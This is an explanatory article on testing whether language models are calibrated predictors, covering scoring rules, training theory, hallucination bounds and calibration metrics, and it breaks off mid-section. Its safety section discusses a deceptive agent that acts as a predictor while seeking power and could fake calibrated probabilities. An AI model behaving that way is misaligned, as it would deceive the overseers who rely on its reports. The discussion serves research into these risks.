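# Measuring whether a language model behaves as a calibrated predictor

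## What a calibrated predictor is, and what it is compared with

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every way the text could continue. The model is a calibrated predictor if its probabilities match real frequencies. For example, of all the continuations it gives a probability of 20 percent, about one in five occurs. Researchers test for this property partly because people use language models to forecast events, answer questions and stand in for survey respondents, and partly because some proposals for using powerful AI safely assume that the model is only a predictor. Every such test compares the model's probabilities with a set of real frequencies, and a fair number of disputes in the field are about which set to use.

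### From a prompt to a distribution over texts

A language model reads and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the model computes one number for each token, and its output layer converts those numbers into probabilities, adding up to 1, that each token comes next. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model might give 0.6 to "are", 0.1 to "were" and the remaining 0.3 to all other tokens.

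Probabilities for single tokens are enough to fix probabilities for whole texts, by the chain rule:

p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens, and the bar means "given". If "are" has probability 0.6 after the prompt, and "missing" has probability 0.05 once "are" is in place, the continuation "are missing" has probability 0.03. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt, runs the model again and repeats. Events are harder to handle than strings, because different strings such as "Heads" and "The coin landed on heads" can mean the same outcome, and their probabilities have to be added. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025), a position paper on what a model's probabilities mean, points out that it is not obvious which outcome "probably heads" should count towards.

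Temperature is a setting that changes the distribution before a token is drawn, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as T approaches zero the program always takes the most likely token. Samples at any temperature other than 1 are therefore not draws from the model's own distribution.

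In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of existing text and adjust it to give more probability to each token that actually came next. They minimise log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what occurred. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for one to which it gave 0.01. The result is a base model, which becomes a tuned model after further training to act as an assistant or reasoner. Part of that training usually minimises the same log loss on instructions paired with helpful responses. Another part scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. Wagner and Abend stress that this kind of score, or reward, applies to a single output and not to a distribution. The reward is highest when the model puts all its probability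 on the best response, though developers commonly limit this by adding a penalty for moving far from the pretrained distribution. There is therefore a much more direct reason to expect calibration from base models than from tuned ones.

### Calibration, accuracy and log loss

The standard definition of calibration comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p they forecast, it rains on a share p of the days given that forecast. This requirement is weak, because a forecaster who says 0.3 every day meets it wherever it rains on 30 percent of days. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) accordingly treats calibration as a minimal requirement. *Calibeating* (2022) recalls an earlier theorem by Foster and Vohra that some procedure guarantees calibrated forecasts whatever the weather. A forecaster can therefore have a good calibration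 record without knowing any meteorology.

Neither calibration nor accuracy guarantees the other. The same paper imagines a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 50 percent every day, and another says 100 percent before each wet day and 0 percent before each dry one. Both are calibrated, but only the second is useful. A third forecaster might say 60 percent before every wet day and 40 percent before every dry one. Predicting rain whenever this forecast is above 50 percent would be right every time, so the forecasts are perfectly accurate as a guide to rain or no rain. They are not calibrated, though, because it rains on all of the 60 percent days rather than on 60 percent of them.

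Log loss responds to both. The constant forecaster averages 0.69 a day, the timid one 0.51 and the perfect one 0. An uncalibrated forecaster can beat a calibrated one on log loss, so a low loss alone does not establish calibration. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) splits scores of this family into calibration and refinement, which is roughly how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones.

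Proper scoring rules are scores whose expected value is best when forecasters report their true probabilities. Log loss is one example. If the chance of rain is 0.7, a report of 0.7 has an expected log loss of 0.61, while a report of 0.9 has a worse one of 0.76. The absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for none, is not a proper scoring rule. Under it, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.42 and a report of 1 has an expected loss of only 0.30, so a forecaster trained on it would learn to overstate its confidence.

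Calibration is only interesting in a language model that also makes sharp predictions. Like the forecaster who never looks outside, a model that ignored the prompt and always gave each token its overall frequency in English would be close to calibrated on ordinary English text, but the text it generated would be incoherent.

### Three ways to read a probability from a model

The weather forecaster announces a probability, but a language model's probability can be obtained in three ways. The token probability is the value the output layer assigns to a token, read directly. The sampled frequency is the share of repeated, independent generations that end in a given answer. The stated probability is a figure or distribution that the model writes in its text.

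A model's stated probability can differ widely from its token probability and sampled frequency. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked two tuned models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, to flip a fair coin and reply only with the result. The token probability of "heads" was about 0.999 in GPT-4.1 and 0.998 in DeepSeek-Chat. The sampled frequency was 100 percent, as each model answered "heads" in all five runs and in five more where the prompt left out the word "fair". A real coin lands heads ten times in a row in about one of every thousand sets of ten flips. Yet a competent model asked to state the probability that a fair coin lands heads should answer 50 percent. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, describe a general pattern in which models can often describe a distribution correctly but still fail to sample from it faithfully.

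Token probability and sampled frequency should agree when the answer is one token long, the temperature is 1 and the answer immediately follows the prompt. In practice they can still differ. When Toney-Wails and Wails asked DeepSeek-Chat to roll a six-sided die, it answered "4" five times out of five, although the average token probability of its answer was about 0.3. Five independent draws at that probability would all give "4" about once in 400 attempts. A setting on the provider's side may explain the gap, but that is a guess. The two measures differ more systematically when the model reasons before answering. Xiao and colleagues note that the token probability is then conditional on the reasoning already written, which may have nearly determined the answer. Estimating the distribution over answers requires repeating the whole generation, including the reasoning, many times. Sampling is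 also the usual substitute when a provider does not expose token probabilities.

The token probability of an answer also depends heavily on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open tuned models had given to questions from four datasets. They held each answer and its stated probability fixed, changed the prompt before it, and measured the average probability of the answer's tokens. The mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which also asked for a confidence figure. In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset, changing the prompt reversed whether the token probability or the stated probability looked better calibrated. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt, and the effect was weaker in base models. A claim that a tuned model is "70 percent confident" therefore means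 little unless the reader knows how the confidence was measured and what text came before the answer.

### Four things to compare it with

Measuring calibration also requires a reference distribution, the real frequencies we compare the model's probabilities with. Four reference distributions are in common use, and a coin can illustrate all of them.

| Reference distribution | The frequency that counts as correct |
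|---|---|
| Text like the training data | How often "heads" follows "The coin came up" in documents the model has not seen |
| Frequencies in the world | How often a particular coin lands heads when somebody tosses it |
| A distribution named in the prompt | 0.7, if the prompt describes a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time |
| The answers of a population | How many people say "heads" when a pollster asks them to call a toss |

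Pretraining rewards a model for matching text like its training data. Whether the model also matches the world depends on how faithfully people write about the world, and they mostly write about what is unusual. Linguists call the resulting distortion reporting bias. For example, *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) cites earlier work by Gordon and Van Durme in which plane crashes got far more news coverage than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may well be more common.

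News coverage of causes of death shows how large the distortion can be. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared United States deaths in 2023 from 15 causes with the share of articles on each in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer made up 56 percent of the deaths but 7 percent of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times. Heart disease alone accounted for 29 percent of the deaths and 2.8 percent of that newspaper's mentions. If a base model trained on the newspaper's articles matched them perfectly, its continuations of a typical news report of a death would give heart disease about a tenth of its real frequency, and a test on unseen articles would not detect the error.

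The gap varies with the prompt and the model. A model that matches text can come close to matching the world when the prompt calls for careful text, such as a table from a public health agency rather than a newspaper front page. Scale also seems to help. Earlier studies had found that smaller models amplified reporting bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked large models of the time, including GPT-3 and PaLM, for the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models could overcome some kinds of reporting bias, namely those that come from which words happen to appear near each other. The colours of things like bananas and grass are common knowledge, so this result is weaker evidence about quantities that few texts record.

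When people disagree about a fact, no single distribution can match both their answers and the correct answer. Wagner and Abend cite a 2022 survey in which roughly 80 percent of American adults said the Earth is round, 10 percent said it is flat and 10 percent were unsure. A model that stands in for survey respondents should say "flat" about one time in ten, but a model that answers a geography question should not.

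Wagner and Abend use cases like this to make a broader objection. If a model is asked to predict the next toss of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, it will be right 70 percent of the time by always answering "heads", but only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) by answering "heads" on a random 70 percent of occasions and "tails" otherwise. A model whose training rewards correct answers should therefore put all its probability on "heads", and a researcher who compares that token probability with 0.7 will report overconfidence. Wagner and Abend consider this comparison a category error, not evidence of poor calibration, and argue that researchers who want the probability of an event should ask the model to state it.

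This is a persuasive account of what tuning rewards, but it does not justify every mismatch. If a user asks for a random flip of a fair coin, the task is to sample an outcome rather than give a best guess, so a model that answers "heads" ten times out of ten still fails. Stated probabilities are not necessarily a better measure, since Wagner and Abend concede that they are often poorly calibrated. The objection also has little relevance to a base model continuing ordinary text, because pretraining fits the token probabilities directly to the data.

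### Simulators, agents and the case from safety

Repeatedly sampling tokens from a well-calibrated base model produces plausible text by whatever sort of author the prompt implies. Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, named this kind of system a simulator, meaning a model whose outputs are draws from its prediction of what would come next, whoever the author is. The essay compares a simulator to the laws of physics, which govern how a person moves but don't have that person's aims. A simulator can produce the words of a schemer or a saint, but the aims belong to the character in the text (Janus's term is "simulacrum") and disappear when the scene changes.

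A goal-directed agent, by contrast, chooses its outputs for their effects on some outcome it favours. *Simulators* argues that pretraining does not push a model towards becoming such an agent. Training scores each prediction against text that already exists, and the model's output never affects what happens next, so the model gets no benefit from trying to steer outcomes. The essay also links this distinction to calibration. Log loss rewards spreading probability across tokens when the next one is uncertain, whereas a system that maximises some reward has no general reason to act more randomly as it becomes less sure. Janus offers this as an argument about incentives and leaves open how to test whether a trained model is a simulator.

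The question matters in practice because *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes getting useful work out of very capable models by treating them purely as predictors. The user supplies a prompt that serves as an observation, and the model predicts what else one would observe in a world where that text exists. A well-chosen prompt might lead it to predict a research paper that competent humans would have written. Hubinger and colleagues recommend predicting humans rather than AI systems, because a faithful prediction of a dangerous AI's output could itself be dangerous.

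One of their examples uses GPT-3.5, a tuned model. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report", which names a research group, in front of the title, it began a report that claimed to present a full solution. They note that this shows only that the model was now predicting a document that makes the claim. They describe the data collection process as a camera pointed at the world. A camera in a vault can still show a diamond in its place after a thief has taken it and set up a screen in front of the lens. A model that predicts the picture perfectly gives the same output in both cases, so its output doesn't show whether the diamond is still there.

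The plan assumes that the model is a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues list other things the same pretraining might produce, including a loose collection of heuristics, an agent that pursues some stand-in for good prediction, and a deceptive agent that behaves as a predictor while it seeks power. They write that nothing can safely be done with a model if all we know is that it was trained to predict, because it could do anything on unfamiliar inputs. They think pretraining is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, but they are less sure that models tuned with human feedback are predictors. Calibration is evidence about whether a model is a predictor, but it does not settle the question, because a capable deceptive agent could report well-calibrated probabilities for as long as that served its purpose.

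## Why training on log loss should produce calibration, and where the argument fails

Pretraining lowers log loss and doesn't explicitly reward calibration. People usually expect calibration anyway because log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the best prediction is the true probability. A model whose probabilities are systematically off could therefore lower its loss with a simple correction, such as changing every 70 percent to 60 percent. Training searches for changes that lower the loss, so it should find a correction that simple. Every step in this argument can be proved mathematically except the claim about what training finds, and most of the argument's problems come from that claim.

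### The correction in the simplest case

Suppose a model predicts an event that either happens or doesn't, and that on the occasions when it says 70 percent, the event happens 60 percent of the time. Its average log loss on those occasions, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is

−0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 = 0.696

If a programmer adds a rule that replaces every 70 percent with 60 percent, the loss becomes

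−0.6 × ln 0.6 − 0.4 × ln 0.4 = 0.673

The rule needs no new information about the events. It looks only at the number the model has already produced.

The saving is 0.023 nats, and it shrinks roughly with the square of the error. A model that assigns 62 percent to an event whose true probability is 60 percent incurs less than 0.001 nats of extra loss, so training puts very little pressure on it to correct the error. The argument therefore supports approximate calibration at best.

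Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) generalize the example to a theorem in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*. For any loss where the true probability is the only best report, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its outputs would lower its expected loss. Among the cases given probability v, the best single report is the rate at which the event happens, so replacing v can lower the loss if and only if that rate differs from v. They call this condition local optimality because it rules out only improvements from a simple correction to the outputs, and a different predictor may still be far better.

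No neural network can apply every function to its own outputs, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version of the result for gradual corrections, which adjust nearby predictions by similar amounts. For squared loss, the square of a smoothed measure of calibration error is at most the amount by which the best gradual correction reduces the loss. If no gradual correction can reduce the loss by more than 0.0001, this smoothed error is at most 0.01.

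They offer heuristic arguments about whether training reaches this point. A few extra layers can compute a gradual correction, so a well-trained deep network has probably learned it already. However, the loss that matters is the loss on new data. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets exactly, which lowered the training loss without a matching drop in the loss on new images, and they were poorly calibrated. Developers often train large language models on each document only once, so the training loss of these models is nearly the same as their loss on new data.

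### From single predictions to the meaning of an answer

This reasoning applies most directly to the next token, but a person who asks for the capital of France cares about the answer, which is the same whether the model writes "Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ask why the probabilities of such answers should be calibrated when the training loss is computed only on individual tokens.

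They start with a function that sorts every possible response into groups, usually by meaning. The model's confidence on a question is the total probability it gives to the most probable group. The model is calibrated if, among questions where this confidence is 70 percent, that group is the correct one 70 percent of the time.

Now suppose it is correct only 60 percent of the time. The correction multiplies the probability of every string in the largest group by the same factor, 0.643, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Before rescaling, the group has probability 0.7 × 0.643 = 0.45 and everything else has 0.30, so after rescaling the group has 0.45 / 0.75, or 60 percent. This again lowers the expected log loss by 0.023 nats, but per answer rather than per token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove (their Theorem 7) that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only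 if no correction of this kind, with a factor that depends only on the confidence, lowers its expected log loss. The theorem holds for any model, any way of grouping answers and any distribution of questions.

A language model has to carry out such a correction one token at a time. The right adjustment for a token depends on how likely the finished answer is to fall in the largest group once that token is in place. If the first token is "Paris" and makes a Paris answer certain, its weight must be multiplied by 0.643. "Rome" has a factor of 1, so its weight does not change. "The" leaves the chance of a Paris answer at 70 percent, so its factor is 1 − 0.357 × 0.7, or 0.75. The model can therefore make the correction only if it can predict its own answer before writing it, though it does not need to predict whether that answer is right.

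Only part of this argument has been proved. The equivalence between calibration and local optimality is rigorous. For the token-by-token step, Nakkiran and colleagues prove (Theorem 10) that a small circuit could compute the corrected token probabilities from the original ones and the model's running predictions of its own answer. The correction is therefore easy to represent, which is weaker than showing that training would learn it. They then assume that base models already make every correction that is easy to learn. An earlier theorem partly supports this by showing that a model that minimises loss over a slightly larger family of models has already made any correction that a smaller family could express. The assumption is unproved but seems plausible, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible at anything.

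The conclusion also applies only to the model's most likely answer. Calibrating the whole distribution over answers would require too many corrections to learn from samples, and Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect such calibration to emerge in general. A base model whose top answer is correct 60 percent of the time when assigned a probability of 60 percent may still divide the remaining 40 percent inaccurately among the other answers.

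### What happened when they tested it

According to the theory, base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, whatever the phrasing, but may lose calibration when they reason before answering or when developers train them on something other than log loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and tuned ("instruct") models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with half a billion to 72 billion parameters. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K, at grade-school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly at competition level. The factual questions came from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, whose makers chose hard questions. Every prompt included five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or (for mathematics only) a chain of thought, meaning written reasoning before the answer. For each question, they drew 50 responses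 at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning, using another language model where simple text matching was not enough. They then compared the largest group's share of the responses with how often its answer was correct.

Nearly all the base models, including some with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Among base models answering directly, calibration error had no visible relation to accuracy. A small model that gets most trivia questions wrong can still assign roughly the right probabilities to its answers. Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, and these were usually overconfident.

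One comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version tuned on example responses with the usual log loss, and a version tuned further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour responses that people preferred over ones they rejected. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. The other two were better calibrated, even though one of them had already been tuned to follow instructions. This fits the theory better than a simple contrast between base and tuned models does, because the theory depends on the loss. However, the comparison covers only one model family, and the DPO stage changed the kind of training data as well as the loss.

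On mathematics, base models became underconfident when they used chain-of-thought reasoning before answering. Across 50 attempts at a GSM8K problem, the most common final answer was almost always correct, but often by a weak plurality. If 60 percent of attempts agree and the agreed answer is right nearly every time, a confidence of 60 percent is far too low. This is probably because reasoning errors lead to many different wrong answers, so no single wrong answer appears often enough to be the most common. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately. To correct its confidence, a reasoning model would need to predict where its reasoning will end up before generating the first token, but the purpose of reasoning is to reach answers that the model cannot produce immediately.

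Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights, to base models from the Qwen2.5 family. They trained the adapter to predict the original model's final answers, right or wrong, from a GSM8K question alone. They then measured how far the adapter's predictions differed from the model's actual answer distribution in 15 cases, covering five model sizes and three answer styles. The model was well calibrated in the cases where the adapter predicted its answers well. Prediction and calibration were both poor in the chain-of-thought cases and when the smallest model answered in sentences.

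This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, partly because the adapter never sees a correct answer. But it covers only 15 cases, from one family and one dataset, and most of the contrast is between reasoning and not reasoning. It is not yet clear whether the probe can rank models within a single answer style.

### Other places where the argument breaks down

Everything above concerns average loss over text like the training data. Prompts unlike that text contribute almost nothing to the average, so training does little to correct the model's confidence on them. For instance, Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common human misconceptions. A model that confidently repeats a popular mistake may be matching its training text well.

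Averaging over different kinds of question can also hide miscalibration. A model could be overconfident on trivia and underconfident on arithmetic, yet look calibrated overall. By the same theory, to be calibrated on each kind, it must also be able to tell the kinds apart. That is easy for datasets as distinct as these four, but perhaps harder for subtler categories, such as questions whose premise is slightly wrong.

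The argument can fail when a model has limited capacity, even with unlimited data. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of an event. Suppose two classes of object are equally common. Measurements of the first are spread evenly from −3 to 1, and measurements of the second from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1 the measurement doesn't help identify the class, so the true probability of the second class is 50 percent. But a logistic curve that climbs from near 0 on the left to near 1 on the right can't stay flat in the middle. At a measurement of 0.75, the curve with the lowest log loss gives about 75 percent. Logistic regression could instead answer 50 percent everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated, but that has a higher loss. Minimising a proper loss therefore moves the method away from calibration.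 Błasiok and colleagues expect large neural networks to do better because they can adjust their outputs in ways that logistic regression can't.

In other cases, a lack of capacity reduces accuracy without harming calibration. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If sentences about men and women are equally common, the model gives each ending a probability of one half, which is calibrated because each is right half the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that any trigram model must choose wrongly at least half the time.

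Tuning towards a reward removes the premise altogether, since the reward is generally not a proper score.

### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

A calibrated model can still produce many false statements about facts that appear once or never in its training data. If it has learned nothing about a person's birthday, the calibrated prediction gives each date about a 1 in 365 chance. But if a program draws one date at random from that prediction and a reader takes it as a claim, the claim will be false about 364 times out of 365. Plausible false statements like this are called hallucinations.

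Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a general version for arbitrary facts, which cannot be worked out from any rule, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday and where. To show that bad data is not to blame, they assume that the training documents contain no errors and at most one such fact each, and that the model writes without a prompt. They also assume that, given the training data, all unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. Calibration here means that statements the model produces with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability on average. This compares the model's output with text rather than with correct answers. They define calibration over statements rather than tokens because trigram models are calibrated on tokens but mostly write gibberish.

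With probability at least 99 percent over training sets, their simplest bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The share seen once matters because of an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the facts in a sample appear exactly once, then about a fifth of the facts in further text will be ones the sample never contained. A calibrated model has to reserve roughly that much probability for new statements. It can't tell the new truths from the new falsehoods, and the falsehoods are vastly more numerous, so nearly all of the reserved probability lands on them.

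If half of all posts about people's lunches describe a lunch that appears only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. The bound does not explain invented references to books and articles, because most books and articles are mentioned many times in a large body of text. Kalai and Vempala suggest looking for other causes of those errors, such as limited model capacity. The bound also does not apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

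The 2023 bound is weak for birthdays. There are only 364 false dates for each true one, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and subtracting it cancels out any realistic share of one-off facts. Kalai and colleagues fix this in 2025 and also add prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". Their corresponding penalty for birthdays is 2/364, about 0.005. If 20 percent of 100 million training examples are birthdays that occur once, the remaining statistical penalty is about 0.015, so the model's error rate must be at least 18 percent minus its miscalibration.

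Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, which is to say whether a given statement is valid. Mix true statements half and half with random false ones, and label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible errors. Then

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when labelling − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

Spellings are easy to label as correct or incorrect, so the inequality does not imply that the model will make spelling mistakes. For unseen birthdays, labelling is no better than guessing and has an error rate close to one half, so almost all of the model's statements about those birthdays must be wrong unless δ is large.

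The term δ is a form of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of real text. If we multiply the model's probabilities for those statements by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1, the slope of the log loss at s = 1 is δ, up to its sign. So if δ isn't zero, a small change in s in one direction lowers the loss, just as replacing 70 percent with 60 did. Requiring δ to be zero is modest, since it applies to only one threshold, and a model that gave every string the same probability would meet it.

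None of this makes hallucination inevitable, despite the earlier paper's title, and Kalai and Vempala themselves warn against that reading. A system that answered from a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would be reliable but badly miscalibrated as a predictor of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also points out that models can abstain when uncertain.

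Kalai and colleagues argue that tuned models still guess because of how benchmarks grade them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers as right or wrong and give no points for "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90 percent, a mistake loses 9 points, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 90 percent. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, retains the claims that one-off details produce unavoidable errors in pretraining and that accuracy scores then reward guessing.

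If calibration forces a model to produce falsehoods, making it less calibrated might reduce them. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on film records. As the share of records seen only once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. They then trained small transformers on invented biographies. Repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times towards the end of training made one of these, T5-Small, overconfident about those examples and cut its hallucinations by roughly 40 percent. Its accuracy when asked for particular facts held steady, but would have kept improving without the repetition.

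The same late repetition increased hallucination in two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chat models. In those models, repetition at the start of training reduced hallucination by 8 to 10 percent. So adding miscalibration does not always reduce hallucination. The bound allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less, but whether it does depends on which outputs receive the extra confidence.

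Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that the root cause of hallucination is innovation, meaning that a model gives probability to statements absent from its training data, rather than calibration. They keep Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions. Suppose the world contains at most K facts and there are U unseen statements, all equally likely to be true. Each unseen statement is then true with probability at most K/U, which is tiny, so a model that gives even one of them some probability almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. With a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, there is at least a 99 percent chance that at least 99.99 percent of the probability the model puts on new statements falls on false ones. More training data does not help unless the model stops making new statements.

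This result is mathematically cleaner than the original, and it corrects the impression that a developer could avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration. But it depends almost entirely on the assumption that true statements absent from the training data look just like false ones absent from it. Das and Srivastava's experiment used models that only count short runs of words in about 2,350 customer reviews, and they leave open whether new statements and false ones are still closely linked in modern language models. The assumption is false in arithmetic, for example, where a model can make a new statement by correctly adding two numbers whose sum appears nowhere in its training data.

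## How calibration and distribution match are scored, and how the scores mislead

Researchers studying calibration usually reduce thousands of predictions to one number per model. That number depends partly on the researcher's choices, such as the number of bins and sampled answers. Two standard scores can also rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

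Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1. Few answers share the same confidence, so a researcher sorts them into bins, often ten of equal width. A reliability diagram shows each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it.

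Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. If 80 percent of the answers fall in a bin with a gap of 0.05 and the rest in a bin with a gap of 0.20, the ECE is 0.08.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. In a bin from 0.7 to 0.8, for example, the model might have confidence 0.72 and accuracy 0.62 on half the cases, and confidence 0.78 and accuracy 0.88 on the other half. Confidence and accuracy both average 0.75, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although each half is off by 0.10. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) includes a proof that, with unlimited data, fixed bins can hide error this way but never add any. Narrower bins reduce the problem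 but leave fewer cases in each bin.

Small bins can make even a perfect forecaster look miscalibrated. A perfect forecaster who says 0.5 on all 20 questions in a bin will rarely see exactly ten of the events happen, and the expected gap between confidence and accuracy is about 0.09. The expected gap falls to about 0.03 with 200 questions and below 0.01 with 2,000. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so chance gaps in different bins don't cancel out.

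Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 cases and 15 bins in each run. The ECE was consistently well above zero. They found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, which is a problem when testing the hypothesis that base models are calibrated. Using bins with equal numbers of cases instead of equal widths reduced the bias, as did subtracting an estimate of the chance gap. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, reports that even with better estimators, a test needs at least 500 cases to reliably detect a calibration error of 10 percent and 10,000 to detect one of 2 percent.

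The number of bins matters most when two models are close. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies in which changing the number of bins reversed which model scored as better calibrated. Large differences are less affected. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), the ECE of the language model LLaMA-3 on non-English questions stayed between 22.8 and 23.3 percent for every bin count tried from 10 to 25, and was always well above its ECE in English.

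ECE is also insensitive to errors in small probabilities. Lane notes that a model can give a probability of 0.001 to events that happen with frequency 0.01, a tenfold error, and add only 0.009 to the score. Such cases are common in next-token prediction because most tokens in the vocabulary have tiny probabilities.

### Smooth calibration error

Even without bins, a tiny change in a model's forecasts can change ECE a lot. Błasiok and colleagues imagine two equally common cases, one where the event never happens and one where it always does. A model that gives both a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If it gives the first 0.49 and the second 0.51, its forecasts are slightly better, but its exact ECE jumps from 0 to 0.49. With equal-width bins, ECE is 0 if the number of bins is odd, so that one bin holds both forecasts, and 0.49 if the number is even.

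They propose to measure how far a model's predictions are, on average, from those of the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. In the example that distance is 0.01. Computing it generally requires knowing more than the predictions and outcomes, but smooth calibration error approximates it from those alone:

smooth calibration error = max over w of the average of w(p) × (y − p)

Here p is the prediction, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and w is any function whose values and slope both stay between −1 and 1. The function w is used to detect patterns in the errors. Because its slope is limited, w has nearly the same value at 0.49 and 0.51, so the score in the example is only 0.005. Without that limit, the formula gives the exact ECE. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) describes smooth calibration error as essentially the best available approximation to the true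 distance, although the two can differ by as much as a number and its square.

Błasiok and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to keep using bins shift all the boundaries by a random amount and add the average bin width to the resulting score. The sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration, but with ten bins it can never be below about 0.1.

### Calibration beyond the top answer

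With more than two possible answers, there are three common definitions of calibration:

- Top-answer calibration: when the most likely answer has probability c, it is correct a share c of the time.
- Class-wise calibration: for every option k, when the model gives k probability c, k is correct a share c of the time.
- Full calibration: when the model's whole forecast is (q₁, …, q_K), each option k is correct a share q_k of the time.

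If a model always gives options A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the true frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, its top answer is perfectly calibrated. But its probabilities for B and C are each off by 0.2, so its average class-wise error is 0.13. Most published results on language models concern only the top answer, as does the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues.

Full calibration is the strictest definition and the hardest to test. If a researcher rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, there are 286 possible forecasts over four options, each needing its own bin, and most of the bins will be empty. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by training a classifier to predict the correct option from the model's forecast, so the estimate depends on how well the classifier learns.

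### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, like log loss. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Versions for more than two options either sum or average over the options, so scores from different papers may be on different scales.

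If we group together all cases with the same forecast, the score splits exactly into three parts:

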